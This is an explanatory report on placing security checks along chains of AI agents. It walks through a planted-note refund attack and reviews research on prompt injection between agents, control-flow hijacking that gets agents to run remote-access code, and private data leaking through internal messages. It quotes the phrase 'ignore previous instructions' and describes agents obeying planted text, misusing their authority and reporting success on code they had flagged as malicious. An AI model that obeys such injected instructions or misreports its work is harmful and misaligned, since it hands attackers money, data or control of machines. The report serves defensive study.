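# Where to place checks along chains of AI agents that hand tasks to each other

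## Chains of agents and the six places a check can sit

A multi-agent system is software in which several AI agents divide a task. One plans, others search, read records or take actions, and one writes the answer. Companies use such systems for customer service, programming and research. Because the agents read text from strangers and can spend money, send messages or change files, their builders add checks. A check is any automatic or human test that can pass, flag, change or block what moves through a point in the chain. Developer documentation often calls it a guardrail. A check can sit at many points in a chain, and one that works well at one point may be useless at another.

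### Agents, tools and handoffs

An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can call tools and act on the results. A tool is an outside function such as a database lookup, a web search or a payment. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* reserves the term "agent" for systems in which the model controls the work, choosing the next step and recognising when the job is finished, so a chatbot that answers a single question does not qualify.

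Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that a model uses a tool by emitting a structured request, called a tool call, with the tool's name and arguments. Other software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation for the model to read. Checks can sit both before the operation runs and before the model reads the result. Developers cannot always add these checks, because Anthropic runs this loop on its own servers for web search and a few other tools, and developers usually see the results only afterwards.

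When several agents work together, an orchestrator often receives the task, splits it up and gives the parts to subagents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with this arrangement for most uses. Each subagent has its own context window (the text the model has in front of it) and returns only a summary of its findings. This keeps the orchestrator's context short, but the orchestrator does not read the pages its subagents read, and critical details often disappear after several handoffs.

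A handoff is any point at which one agent passes a task, or the result of one, to another. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* distinguishes two ways of handing over a task, based on which agent owns the final answer. In a delegation, the sender keeps control, waits for a result and writes the reply. In a transfer, the receiving agent takes over the conversation. (OpenAI uses the word "handoff" only for transfers.) For example, when a customer asks where an order is, a triage agent may transfer the conversation to an orders agent, which answers directly. In OpenAI's toolkit, the receiving agent gets the conversation so far, including anything harmful already in it. A delegation also returns a result that the builder can inspect. After a transfer, nothing comes back to the sender unless the builder has added a way back, and the final answer comes from a different agent.

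### Why a model can mistake data for instructions

Prompt injection is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the request, as in the OpenAI guide's example of a user who tells the system to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the user's own account. It is indirect when it arrives in data the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve the application. The user in this case is the recruiter, who has asked for nothing improper.

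The weakness arises because a model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request, a fetched web page and its own earlier output as one sequence of tokens, or word fragments. Labels mark the source of each part, and training is supposed to make the model obey the user's part and use the tool's part only as information. Older software had a similar problem with SQL injection, in which an attacker enters database commands in a form field. Programmers learned to stop it by fixing the query's structure before adding the user's input. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this remedy does not carry over because SQL's grammar lets a parser tell commands from data, and natural language has no grammar that does this.

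Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that the models they tested identified the source of text more by how it sounded than by its label. They trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, using identical passages under different labels so that the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. They then relabelled real user messages as tool output. In four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, the classifiers still gave the text a 76 to 88% probability of being the user's. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a secret file, attackers succeeded 2% of the time when the planted command registered least strongly as user text, and 70% when it registered most strongly.

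*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that no model can perfectly prevent prompt injection if it processes instructions and data through shared representations without an enforced separation. The proof does not rule out low attack success rates. The Decoder reports that in a test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% against Opus 4.8.

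Researchers are also trying to change the architecture. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) trained two small models to take the system prompt, the user's input and the response in separate streams, and the models resisted injection better without any training on attacks. Even a clean separation would not stop every attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that hostile data can corrupt the arguments of a tool call even when the agent follows no planted instruction. A false delivery status, for example, is enough to trigger an undeserved refund.

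### An order, a refund and a planted note

An online shop might run its customer service on three agents. An orchestrator talks to customers and delegates tasks to an order agent, which can read order records, and a refund agent, which can call a payment tool. A customer's £40 kettle has not arrived. The courier's staff fill in a delivery notes field in the order record, and somebody with access to that field has written that the parcel is lost and that support systems must refund £900 to an account ending in 7719. The customer doesn't know about the note. We assume the attack works at every stage.

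| Step | What happens | Check that fits here |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks where the kettle is and whether a refund is possible | Entry |
| 2 | The orchestrator asks the order agent for the status of the order | Outbound message |
| 3 | The order agent requests the record | Tool call |
| 4 | The database returns the record, planted note included | Tool result |
| 5 | The order agent reports a lost parcel and a refund of £900 due to account 7719 | Return message |
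| 6 | The orchestrator tells the refund agent to pay that sum to that account | Outbound message |
| 7 | The refund agent calls the payment tool with the amount and the account | Tool call |
| 8 | The payment system moves the money and confirms | Tool result |
| 9 | The refund agent reports that the refund is done | Return message |
| 10 | The orchestrator apologises to the customer and writes that a refund is on its way | Exit |

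Even this short chain has ten points where a check can sit, across the six kinds of place. Builders do not always have all six available. The agent guardrails in Microsoft's Foundry platform, for instance, cover user input, tool calls, tool responses and final output, but have no separate point for messages between agents.

### What a check can see at each place

An entry check covers only the customer's words. It runs early enough to prevent any harm those words would cause, and it is the natural place to stop the user who demands $1,000. In the kettle case, the request is honest and the planted note is in a database that no agent has opened yet, so even a perfect entry check would pass this run.

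The attack first becomes visible at step 4, where a tool-result check inspects the note exactly as the attacker wrote it, before any money has moved. The check cannot determine whether the order agent will obey the note or ignore it. It also has to handle records that contain legitimate instructions, such as a courier's "leave with the neighbour". The same kind of check at step 8 is much less useful, because the confirmation it inspects arrives after the payment.

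Message checks examine text that an agent has already processed. On the return path at step 5, the order agent may have turned the attacker's command into a dry finding that the parcel was lost and £900 is due. A filter for attack language would then have little to detect, and without the record it could not trace the sum to a courier's note. A check at this point is still early enough to protect everything downstream, but too late to prevent anything the order agent did with its own tools, which in this case it used only to read.

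This step also undoes a sensible precaution. David C passes on a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. In keeping with this rule, the agent that reads strangers' text cannot pay anyone, but the report at step 5 passes the stranger's request to agents that can. Applied strictly, the rule would also remove the privileges of the orchestrator and the refund agent. OWASP (2025), a non-profit body that catalogues software risks, lists insecure communication between agents as a separate risk, and *Beyond Single-Model Injection* describes messages as an injection channel that perimeter defences cannot detect.

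On the outbound path, the message at step 2 is harmless, so a check there would find nothing. The message at step 6 is harmful. It now comes from the orchestrator, which the refund agent has most reason to obey, and it names an amount and an account. A check at this point can compare both with shop policy one step before the payment, but it cannot determine from the message alone who first proposed them.

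A tool-call check at step 7 is the last check that can stop the payment. It receives the proposed action in structured form, so it can apply simple rules: a refund may not exceed the price of the order, and it must go back to the card that paid. Both rules would block the £900 payment, and neither requires understanding language. David C argues for safeguards like these, which limit what the system can do regardless of what text has reached the model. A person can also do the check, and OpenAI's guide lists large refunds and payments among the actions that should wait for human review. A tool-call check can miss a false reason for the call. If the note had merely claimed a loss that never happened, a £40 refund to the customer's own card would have satisfied both rules. The check also misses harm that involves no tool call, such as false advice to the customer.

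The exit check examines the reply before the customer sees it, so it can hold back private data or a false statement in time, but it cannot recall the £900. The answer at step 10 also doesn't look suspicious, because an honest run would have produced the same polite apology and promised refund. Attackers can aim for a reply that looks normal. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which most scenarios counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no sign of it. In one scenario, an email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read, leaves it out of the summary, and presents the rest as usual.

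A whole-run check judges the recorded sequence of steps together, so it has no single place in the chain. It can compare the customer's modest question with the £40 price, the courier's note and the £900 payment. Some harm is visible only this way. Microsoft gives an example in its introduction to a specification for agent controls: an agent can safely use an access token for the chat service Slack to post a meeting summary, unless it has read a confidential document earlier in the session. A whole-run check that runs after the end can only trigger repairs. Builders can also run one before each action on the history so far, as Microsoft's specification allows, and it may then still prevent harm. Either way, the check needs complete records and software to read them, because the logs are, according to Dziemian and colleagues, too long and complex for people to inspect effectively.

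### Measuring a check

Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that reach the attacker's goal. For the whole competition:

8,648 successful attacks ÷ 271,588 attempts = 3.2%

The rates for the 13 models behind that average ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%. The average depends heavily on what counts as an attempt. Participants could see the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 attacks. If only those count as attempts, the success rate is 12.8%. Success rates also depend on whether they cover one try or many. VentureBeat reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, working in a graphical interface without extra safeguards. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, but by the 200th attempt the rate had reached 78.6%.

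The other two measures describe the check itself. Say the shop tries out its tool-result check on 1,000 honest records and 50 with planted notes. The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the check blocks:

20 honest records blocked ÷ 1,000 honest records = 2%

The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it lets through:

5 planted notes passed ÷ 50 planted notes = 10%

A missed note becomes a successful attack only if an agent acts on it. If the order agent ignores three of the five missed notes and the other two lead to a payment, the attack success rate is 2 in 50, or 4%. False positives add up along the chain. If a check with a 2% false positive rate sits at all ten points and the errors are independent, about 18% of honest runs will be blocked at least once. Adding checks does not reduce misses as reliably as it increases false positives, because two copies of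 the same filter tend to miss the same wording.

Every check therefore has a position, which determines what it receives and when, and a separate ability to recognise harm in what it receives. A filter for the phrase "ignore previous instructions" is in the right place at step 4 but still passes the courier's note, which does not contain the phrase. David C warns that attackers can reword such phrases endlessly. The refund limit is a crude rule that is very effective at step 7, but at step 10 it would have no amount to read. If an experiment moves a check and gives it a better filter at the same time, the results cannot show which change helped.

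## Attacks carried by messages between agents

In the kettle example, the £900 demand reaches the payment tool because the orchestrator believes the order agent and the refund agent believes the orchestrator. Since early 2025, researchers have shown that several common frameworks and at least one commercial product behave in much the same way. Their attacks exploit two different weaknesses. Sometimes an outsider gets onto the connection between two agents and changes a message on its way. More often nobody touches the message, because a genuine agent has read something hostile and passes it on itself. A cryptographic signature on each message would expose the outsider's changes, but the genuine agent's message would carry a valid signature. (Messages can also spread private data with no attacker involved, which the AgentLeak benchmark measures.)

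### Altering messages in transit

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who can only read and alter the messages that reach one agent, the victim. The attacker cannot change any agent, tool or database, and does not know how the agents are connected or which models they use. The researchers have in mind agents that run on different servers and communicate over a network that somebody can tap. If all the agents run inside one program on one machine, an attacker would have to break into that machine first, and would then have easier ways to do harm.

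The attacker uses its own language model to read each message meant for the victim, judge how well its previous instruction worked, and write a new one that suits the victim's role. The victim's reply then carries the effect to the other agents. In tests by He and colleagues, the attacker tried to make the whole system either refuse to help or do something specific. On multiple-choice questions in biology and physics, the specific action was to give a wrong answer according to a fixed rule. On programming tasks, it was to add a function that scans the names of users' files.

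They built the target systems in AutoGen and Camel, two open-source frameworks, and ran the agents on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack succeeded more than 40% of the time in every arrangement they tried. In an AutoGen chain, where each agent hears only from the one before it, the specific behaviour appeared in 88 to 97% of cases. When three agents could all talk to each other, the rate for wrong answers fell to 44–51%, but the extra function still appeared in 92–96% of programming tasks. They suggest that the other agents notice a wrong answer and object to it, whereas an extra function is easier to accept because the program still works. Agents that check one another are therefore likely to miss harm that does not interfere with the task.

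The attack also succeeded more often when the victim was closer to the final decision. In the AutoGen system where all agents talk to each other, altering the messages to the second speaker produced the wrong biology answer 43.9% of the time, compared with 95.3% for the third and last speaker. In a tree-shaped system, the rate was 40.7% for an agent at the bottom and 67.4% for the agent it reported to. A builder who can protect only some connections should start with those closest to the final decision.

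He and colleagues then attacked two finished applications, MetaGPT and ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. MetaGPT passes work down a chain with no step for correcting it, and the attack succeeded 76 to 100% of the time, depending on which of four roles it targeted. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the chief executive or the chief product officer, but it succeeded 45 to 69% of the time through the chief technology officer and the programmer, who help write the code. The researchers attribute the attack's failure through the first two roles to ChatDev's rules, which fix the goal and expected output of each phase. This result is their only evidence about defences, since they did not test any. It suggests that a strict format can work as a check on messages from agents that have no legitimate reason to send code, but that it helps much less with agents that are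 supposed to send it.

### Hijacking the order of work

*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) studies an attacker who controls only a web page or a file that the user asks the system to open, and who does not tamper with the connections between agents. The attacker tries to get the system's code-running agent to start a program that gives the attacker remote control of the machine.

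The hostile text is written to look like an error report. The agent that opens the page or file passes this text to the orchestrator as the status of its task, and the orchestrator treats it as an ordinary report. An orchestrator is supposed to react to errors by trying another way, and here the other way is to use the code-running agent. Triedman and colleagues call this control-flow hijacking, because the attacker influences which agent works next. They describe the reading agent as a "confused deputy", an established computer security term for a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its authority.

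The researchers tested CrewAI, MetaGPT, and AutoGen with three ways of choosing the next agent. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though CrewAI worked only with the two OpenAI models. When a web page led the system to download a further file, the attack's average success rate ranged from 45 to 64% across the five set-ups. These averages are approximate, because simple means of the published rates for each model are higher for four of the five. Rates for individual combinations ranged from 2 to 100%. In AutoGen, the attack still worked about a third of the time when the page contained only a screenshot of the hostile text, which is a problem for any tool-result check that reads only text.

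The same models behaved quite differently when the request came straight from the user. GPT-4o never carried out a direct request to open such a connection, yet the hijacking web page succeeded against systems running on it 58 to 90% of the time. One agent's caution did not always stop the others. In one logged AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to write the program, but the file-reading agent then wrote one itself, with a comment warning against running it, and another agent ran it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and put warnings in it, but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to run the code. A message check would have found nothing alarming in that report, but a tool-call check would have examined the code containing the warnings.

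Triedman and colleagues did not test any defences either. A tool-result check could stop the attack, but only if it recognised a false error report, which contains none of the usual phrases about ignoring instructions. On the return path, ordinary software could compare the reported error with the status that the file system or web server returned. The last opportunity to stop the attack is a tool-call check before any code runs. A program that connects to an unknown server is a fairly clear case for refusal.

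Trail of Bits' *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* reproduces the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit and adds other routes to the same code-running agent. In one demonstration, the hostile instruction comes from a malicious tool given to the web agent. In another, a page plants a false user preference in the agent's stored memory, and the harm follows only when the user later visits a different page. The security firm gives no success rates, so its demonstrations show that these routes can work, but not how often.

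In one attack, the web agent had a security tool that used a model to inspect web content. The attack got past the tool because the instruction was in the web address itself, which a user might paste in or a trusted agent might supply. An entry check could have caught the instruction in a pasted address, and a check on the handoff to the code-running agent could have caught it in either case. Trail of Bits concludes that security checks belong in the software that coordinates the agents. An agent that runs its own check can be manipulated into misreporting the result.

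### A chat user and a support ticket

Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* considers an attacker who can only type into a chatbot, like any ordinary user. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tested a sample application on Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agent systems. In it, a supervisor agent coordinated three others, which forecast energy use, advised on solar panels and managed peak demand. All four ran on Amazon's Nova Premier v1 model.

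The researchers worked out how the application routed requests and what each agent could do, then wrote requests that got the supervisor to pass their text, unchanged, to an agent they chose. The targeted agents paraphrased their instructions and described their tools, and one opened a fraudulent ticket for a refund and credits. Bedrock can also send simple requests straight to a specialist agent, which then answers the user directly. In that mode, telling the supervisor to be careful offers no protection, because the supervisor handles neither the request nor the reply.

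Unit 42 ran these tests with Bedrock's protections off. When it turned on the built-in Guardrail against prompt attacks, all the attacks failed. Unit 42 and Amazon also confirmed that Bedrock's pre-processing step, which classifies a request before any agent acts on it, blocks the attacks when properly configured. This makes sense, because the user's request contains the attacker's full text. But Unit 42 gives no success rates and does not describe trying to reword the attacks to get past the Guardrail. The result shows that the protection stops these particular attacks and that a builder who leaves it off is exposed to them.

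The Hacker News (2025) reported that the security company AppOmni had found a weakness in Now Assist, a set of agents from the business software firm ServiceNow that companies already use. Text in a support ticket could lead one agent to recruit a more powerful one. AppOmni researcher Aaron Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read other people's, and planted an instruction in a ticket. When an administrator asked an agent to categorise that ticket, the agent read the instruction and brought in a second agent that could edit records. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the one that the low-privileged user could read. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights.

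The attack worked because Now Assist agents normally act with the rights of whoever started the conversation, in this case the administrator. Under David C's rule of thumb, the agents would have had the rights of the person who wrote the ticket. The settings that let agents find and call each other were also on by default. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout the attack and did not stop it.

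AppOmni does not say how often the attack worked or which model the agents used, and its article promotes a monitoring product that Costello built. However, the mechanism is not in dispute, since ServiceNow confirmed to AppOmni that the agents were behaving as intended. TechRadar's *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider* reports that ServiceNow changed only its documentation. AppOmni's main remedy is to have a person approve tool calls. An administrator who wanted a ticket categorised has a good chance of noticing that something is wrong when the agent asks to edit a record or send an email. AppOmni also recommends putting agents in separate teams, so that an agent that reads tickets cannot call one that can edit records.

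### What a signature can prove

OWASP's (2025) list of ten risks, compiled with more than 100 experts, separates tampering from absorbed instructions. Its entry on insecure communication between agents (ASI07) covers messages that an attacker can forge, alter or replay. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026), who co-leads the OWASP list, gives the example of an attacker who registers a fake agent with a copied description, so that other agents accept it and send it their instructions. *Agentic Security* places instructions hidden in documents, emails or another agent's output under a separate entry on the hijacking of an agent's goals. Microsoft likewise defines ASI07 by weak authentication or integrity checks. The two entries overlap slightly, since Sotiropoulos's summary of ASI07 also mentions a lack of "semantic validation", meaning a check on what a message says.

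To sign a message, the sender's software computes a short code from the text and a secret key. The receiver's software can then verify the code, which becomes invalid if even one character of the message changes. If the sender also signs a serial number or a time, an attacker cannot reuse an old message unnoticed. Signatures would defeat the attack by He and colleagues as long as the attacker had no agent's key. They would not have helped against the other attacks described so far, in which every message came unaltered from the agent that appeared to have sent it.

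*Beyond Single-Model Injection*, which Rudrendu Kumar Paul and Sourav Nandy presented at a workshop of the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026, measures signing and checks on content side by side. Their attacker controls some of the content that agents process, such as a user's request, a document or a database record, but none of the agents. They list 14 ways to attack such a system, in four categories:

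- Three come through user input. The text overrides the orchestrator's instructions, imitates a system message or changes the task midway.
- Four come through tool outputs: poisoned documents, poisoned responses from other software, altered data formats and false tool descriptions.
- Four come through messages. An agent's output may instruct the receiver, imitate a system message, crowd the receiver's instructions out of its context window, or bring in agents that should not be involved.
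- Three turn the orchestrator's own coordination against the system, so that it sends work to the wrong agent, combines poisoned results or fails to stop.

Paul and Nandy tried 50 attack texts for each of the 14 attack categories on a six-agent system that analysed financial documents, and reworked texts that failed in early rounds. They ran the system on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate of the three. The rates by category were as follows:

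| Defence | User input | Tool outputs | Messages | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in system prompts only | 19% | 43% | 31% | 28% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 19% | 43% | 2.8% | 18% |
| Content filter at every agent boundary | 8.4% | 9.5% | 31% | 22% |
| Tools limited by role | 19% | 34% | 31% | 16% |
| Anomaly detection on message traffic | 14% | 38% | 24% | 4.5% |
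| All four defences | 3.8% | 4.6% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

Signing made no difference to attacks through tool outputs, as expected, because a poisoned document influences an agent before any agent signs anything. The fall from 31% to 2.8% for attacks through messages is harder to interpret. Paul and Nandy attribute it to the inability of injected instructions to forge a signature, but an agent that has adopted an injected instruction signs its own output, so no forgery is needed. The fall would make sense if the test inserted messages from outside, or if receivers used the record of origin to reject suspicious content, but Paul and Nandy do not say which happened. The 2.8% figure also seems inconsistent with their other results. They credit signing with preventing three of the four message attacks, but the fourth, which crowds out the receiver's instructions, succeeded 28% of the time, and that alone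 would keep the average for the category at 7%.

The content filter showed the opposite pattern. It inspected every message that entered or left an agent and cut attacks through tool outputs by 78%, yet attacks through messages stayed at 31%. If that figure is right, a filter that recognises a hostile instruction in a document can fail on a similar one in a message from another agent. This would fit the order agent's matter-of-fact report of a £900 refund. The paper does not comment on the result, and its headline figure is also inconsistent. It reports a 4.2% success rate with all four defences, but the weighting that produces its starting figure of 31.2% gives 3.2%. The numbers broadly support the distinction between signing and content checks but are too uncertain to show how much either one helps with messages.

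The record of origin may be more useful than the signature. Trail of Bits proposes a similar record, in which each input carries a label for its source and every agent that handles the input adds to the label. Software that does not depend on a model then blocks forbidden routes. In the shop, such software could refuse any payment whose account number came from a courier's note. However, a model blends everything it has read, so no software can reliably tell which source a given sentence came from. The safe rule is to mark everything an agent writes after reading a courier's note, but that would also mark the reports that support legitimate refunds. The builder then has to decide which marked details may pass anyway. An order number and a delivery status might be allowed, but an account number should come from the shop's own payment records.

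### Is the message only a relay?

All of these demonstrations except the attack by He and colleagues start outside the messages between agents. One could therefore argue that the real weakness is the unchecked web page or user request, and that the message only passes the attack along.

| Demonstration | Where the attacker's text enters | Earliest check in position | Last check before the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
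| He and colleagues | A message between agents | Message | Exit |
| Triedman and colleagues | A web page or file | Tool result | Tool call that runs the code |
| Trail of Bits | A page, tool or web address | Tool result, or entry for a pasted address | Tool call that runs the code |
| Unit 42 | The user's request | Entry | Tool call that opens the ticket, or exit for disclosed instructions |
| AppOmni | A support ticket | Tool result | Tool call that edits the record |

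This is correct about where attacks enter. Reliable checks on user requests and outside data would stop four of the five before any agent wrote a message. So a builder with no check on outside data should not start by checking messages, and signing messages would be a particularly poor first step for agents that run in a single program.

Checks at the entrance miss some attacks. ServiceNow's protection failed even though it was on, and the web filter in the Trail of Bits demonstration never received the text that mattered. Pages, tools, stored memory and web addresses all led to the same code-running agent, so one check on what is handed to that agent, or on the code it is about to run, also covers routes that the builder has not thought of. When the harm requires a tool, checking the tool call is stronger than checking the handoff, as it was for the £900 refund.

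Triedman and colleagues offer some evidence that passing through several agents makes an attack stronger. In four of their five set-ups, they also tried three older prompt-injection texts, which told the agent outright what to do. These succeeded 0 to 1% of the time, against 45 to 64% for the false error reports. But the two kinds of attack differ in wording as well as in how they use the other agents. The researchers' baselines did not include a false error report given to a single agent that could both read files and run code, so the results don't show how much of the difference comes from the handoffs and how much from a better disguise. In some runs, one agent refused or noticed the danger and the system went ahead anyway. These runs are better evidence that handoffs themselves do harm, though the paper describes them as individual cases and does not count them.

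Nearly all the success rates here come from models that their makers have since replaced: GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3. Newer models may resist attacks better, but the older results conflict on whether stronger models do. He and colleagues found that a system running on a stronger model resisted altered messages better. But when Triedman and colleagues tried to steal data through CrewAI, they succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator than with the weaker GPT-4o mini in all four comparisons, probably because the stronger model was better at completing an attack with several steps. The MAS-Guard experiment provides rates for models from 2026.

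## AgentLeak: private data that leaks inside the chain but not in the answer

Agents can spread private data along a chain without any attacker. The refund agent needs little more than an order number and an amount to pay for the lost kettle. But the order agent may send back the whole customer record, including the home address and past purchases, and the orchestrator may pass it all on. The customer then reads the same short apology as before, so an exit check finds nothing wrong. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured how often this happens. It describes a healthcare system in which a scheduling agent gave the user a clean appointment confirmation but had sent the patient's complete medical record to another agent.

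### How the benchmark works

The researchers at Polytechnique Montréal wrote 1,000 scenarios, 250 each for healthcare, finance, law and corporate work such as staff investigations. Each scenario has a task, such as booking a follow-up appointment and checking the patient's insurance with the billing department. It also has a "vault" of private fields and a list of the fields that the task allows. The median vault holds 29 fields, and the median list has three. Two experts rated every field, and a field went on the list only if both thought the task at least probably required it. Half the scenarios involve no attacker. In the other half, the attacks range from poisoned web content to a compromised agent.

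AgentLeak ran its scenarios on five models: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and Mistral Large. Each model did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as an orchestrator with one subagent, which the paper calls a coordinator and a worker. Excluding 21 incomplete recordings left 4,979 runs, each containing both versions of the task.

AgentLeak identifies seven channels through which data can leak: final answers, messages between agents, tool-call arguments, tool results, shared memory, logs and saved files. It measures leaks through final answers, messages and shared memory in all 4,979 runs, and through tool-call arguments and logs in a sample of 100 scenarios per model. It offers only a demonstration for tool results and saved files.

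A channel leaks when its content reveals a private field that the task does not allow. If V is the vault, A the allowed fields and C the content of a channel, there is a leak when, for at least one field v that is in V but not in A:

similarity(v, C) > 0.72

AgentLeak detects leaks in three stages. The first searches for unique marker strings planted in the vault, and the second searches for formats such as social security and card numbers. In the third, a small language model, Qwen-2.5-7B, checks whether a passage reveals a private fact in different words, for example by mentioning that a patient is being treated for diabetes. On 1,000 test passages, the first two stages found 18% of the leaks, and adding the third raised this to 93%. A message check that only matches patterns would therefore miss most of the leaks the benchmark counts.

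El Yagoubi and colleagues call their leak rates lower bounds because the judge misses some paraphrases. But the rates could also be too high, because the full detection process flagged 4.8% of harmless passages and a single false alarm is enough to mark a channel as leaking. An expert reviewed 100 of the detected leaks and agreed that 94 were leaks.

### Where the runs leaked

| Channel | Single agent | Orchestrator and subagent |
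|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | None exist | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | None exists | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

With two agents, the final answers leaked less private data, but more runs leaked it somewhere in the chain. The second agent may have little to do with the improvement in the answers. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge that the two-agent version gave the orchestrator a more structured task, which could by itself have made the answers shorter. They did not give the single agent the same structure, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the second agent from the effect of the structure.

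Shared memory never leaked in a run where both the messages and the answer were clean. So in this layout, a builder who already inspects messages and answers would find no more leaking runs by also inspecting memory. Memory can still make a leak worse, because it may outlast the task.

Attackers barely changed how often messages leaked private data. It happened in 69.3% of runs without an attacker, 70.6% with a weak one and 66.3% with a strong one. The paper also reports that attacks succeeded 79.9% of the time, but it counts any leak in an attacked run as a success, whatever caused it. Since more than two-thirds of runs leaked without an attacker, that figure is a poor measure of the attacks' effect.

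The models seem to leak because they copy whatever is in their context. *ToolPrivacyBench* (2026) describes the same behavior in agents that use tools, where a model treats any fact it encounters during a task as available for every later step. In one healthcare case, a model copied clinical and payment details into an administrative handoff. It completed the task correctly, so a test of task success would have missed the leak.

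All five models tested in AgentLeak are now old, and El Yagoubi and colleagues tested only one layout at scale, with two agents. Larger chains may leak more or less. The project page also lists three models that the paper did not test, including Gemini 1.5 Pro, and gives GPT-4o a message leak rate of 71.2%, compared with 76.8% in the paper. Yet both give the same averages: 68.8% for messages, 27.2% for answers and 41.7% for runs that leaked only internally. Different sets of models are very unlikely to produce three identical averages, so at least one of the two tables is probably wrong.

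Newer tests support the general pattern more than the exact percentages. *AgentSCOPE* (Ngong, Murugesan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Depending on the model, final outputs leaked private data in 24 to 40% of scenarios, while 82 to 94% had a privacy violation at some step. The benchmark has only 62 scenarios, all about one fictional user. The rates also depend heavily on the detector. For GPT-5, a keyword search found violations in 53% of scenarios and a judge model in 82%. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) found leaks in 23.1% of attacked AgentLeak cases with GPT-5.6-Terra, a 2026 model, but it measured a different set of channels.

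AgentSCOPE tested a single agent working with its tools, so the gap between clean answers and clean runs can be wide even without a second agent. Most violations occurred when the user's request or a tool's response contained more data than the task needed, so the agent had the excess before it wrote anything. In the shop, the remedy would be to let the order agent look up a delivery status without receiving the rest of the customer record.

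### The share of leaks that an exit check misses

El Yagoubi and colleagues' best-known claim is that audits of the final output alone "miss 41.7% of violations". By their own definition, the figure is the share of all runs in which the final answer was clean but the messages or the shared memory leaked:

2,076 runs with only internal leaks ÷ 4,979 runs = 41.7%

The denominator includes every run that leaked nothing at all. To find the share of leaking runs that an audit would miss, one has to leave those out. The final answer leaked in 27.2% of runs, or about 1,354. Runs with a leaking answer and runs with only internal leaks cannot overlap, so their numbers can be added:

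1,354 + 2,076 = 3,430 leaking runs, or 68.9% of all runs

2,076 ÷ 3,430 = 60.5%

An audit of final answers would therefore miss about 60% of the runs that leaked. AgentLeak calls the 27.2% and the 41.7% "not additive" in a caption, but they do add up to the paper's own total of 68.9%. Neither percentage is a share of violations, because the researchers recorded only whether each channel leaked in a run. A message with one forbidden field counts the same as a message with twenty.

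The choice of denominator also changes how the models compare. The last column below shows runs with only internal leaks as a share of all leaking runs.

| Model | Answer leaked | Only internal leaks, share of all runs | Only internal leaks, share of leaking runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 24.8% | 88.3% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 59.6% | 77.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 41.3% | 60.6% |
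| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 48.7% | 50.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 41.2% | 34.2% | 45.4% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked least overall and had the fewest hidden leaks as a share of all runs. But when it did leak, an exit check would have missed the leak almost nine times in ten. A model that keeps private data out of its answers leaves an exit check little to find, even if it still shares too much in internal messages. Few alerts from an exit check therefore don't mean that the internal messages are free of leaks.

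Even the 60.5% figure overstates how well the exit check protects data, because it measures detection, not prevention. Messages leaked in 68.8% of runs and at least one channel leaked in 68.9%, so nearly every run with a leaking answer also had leaking messages. An exit check can hold back such an answer, but the subagent has already received the data.

### Whether a message between two agents can be a leak

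These figures depend on counting an unneeded field in an internal message as a leak. One could object that both agents belong to the same system and run on the same model, and that no outsider reads their messages. If the orchestrator is allowed to hold the whole medical record, it is unclear who is harmed when its subagent holds it too.

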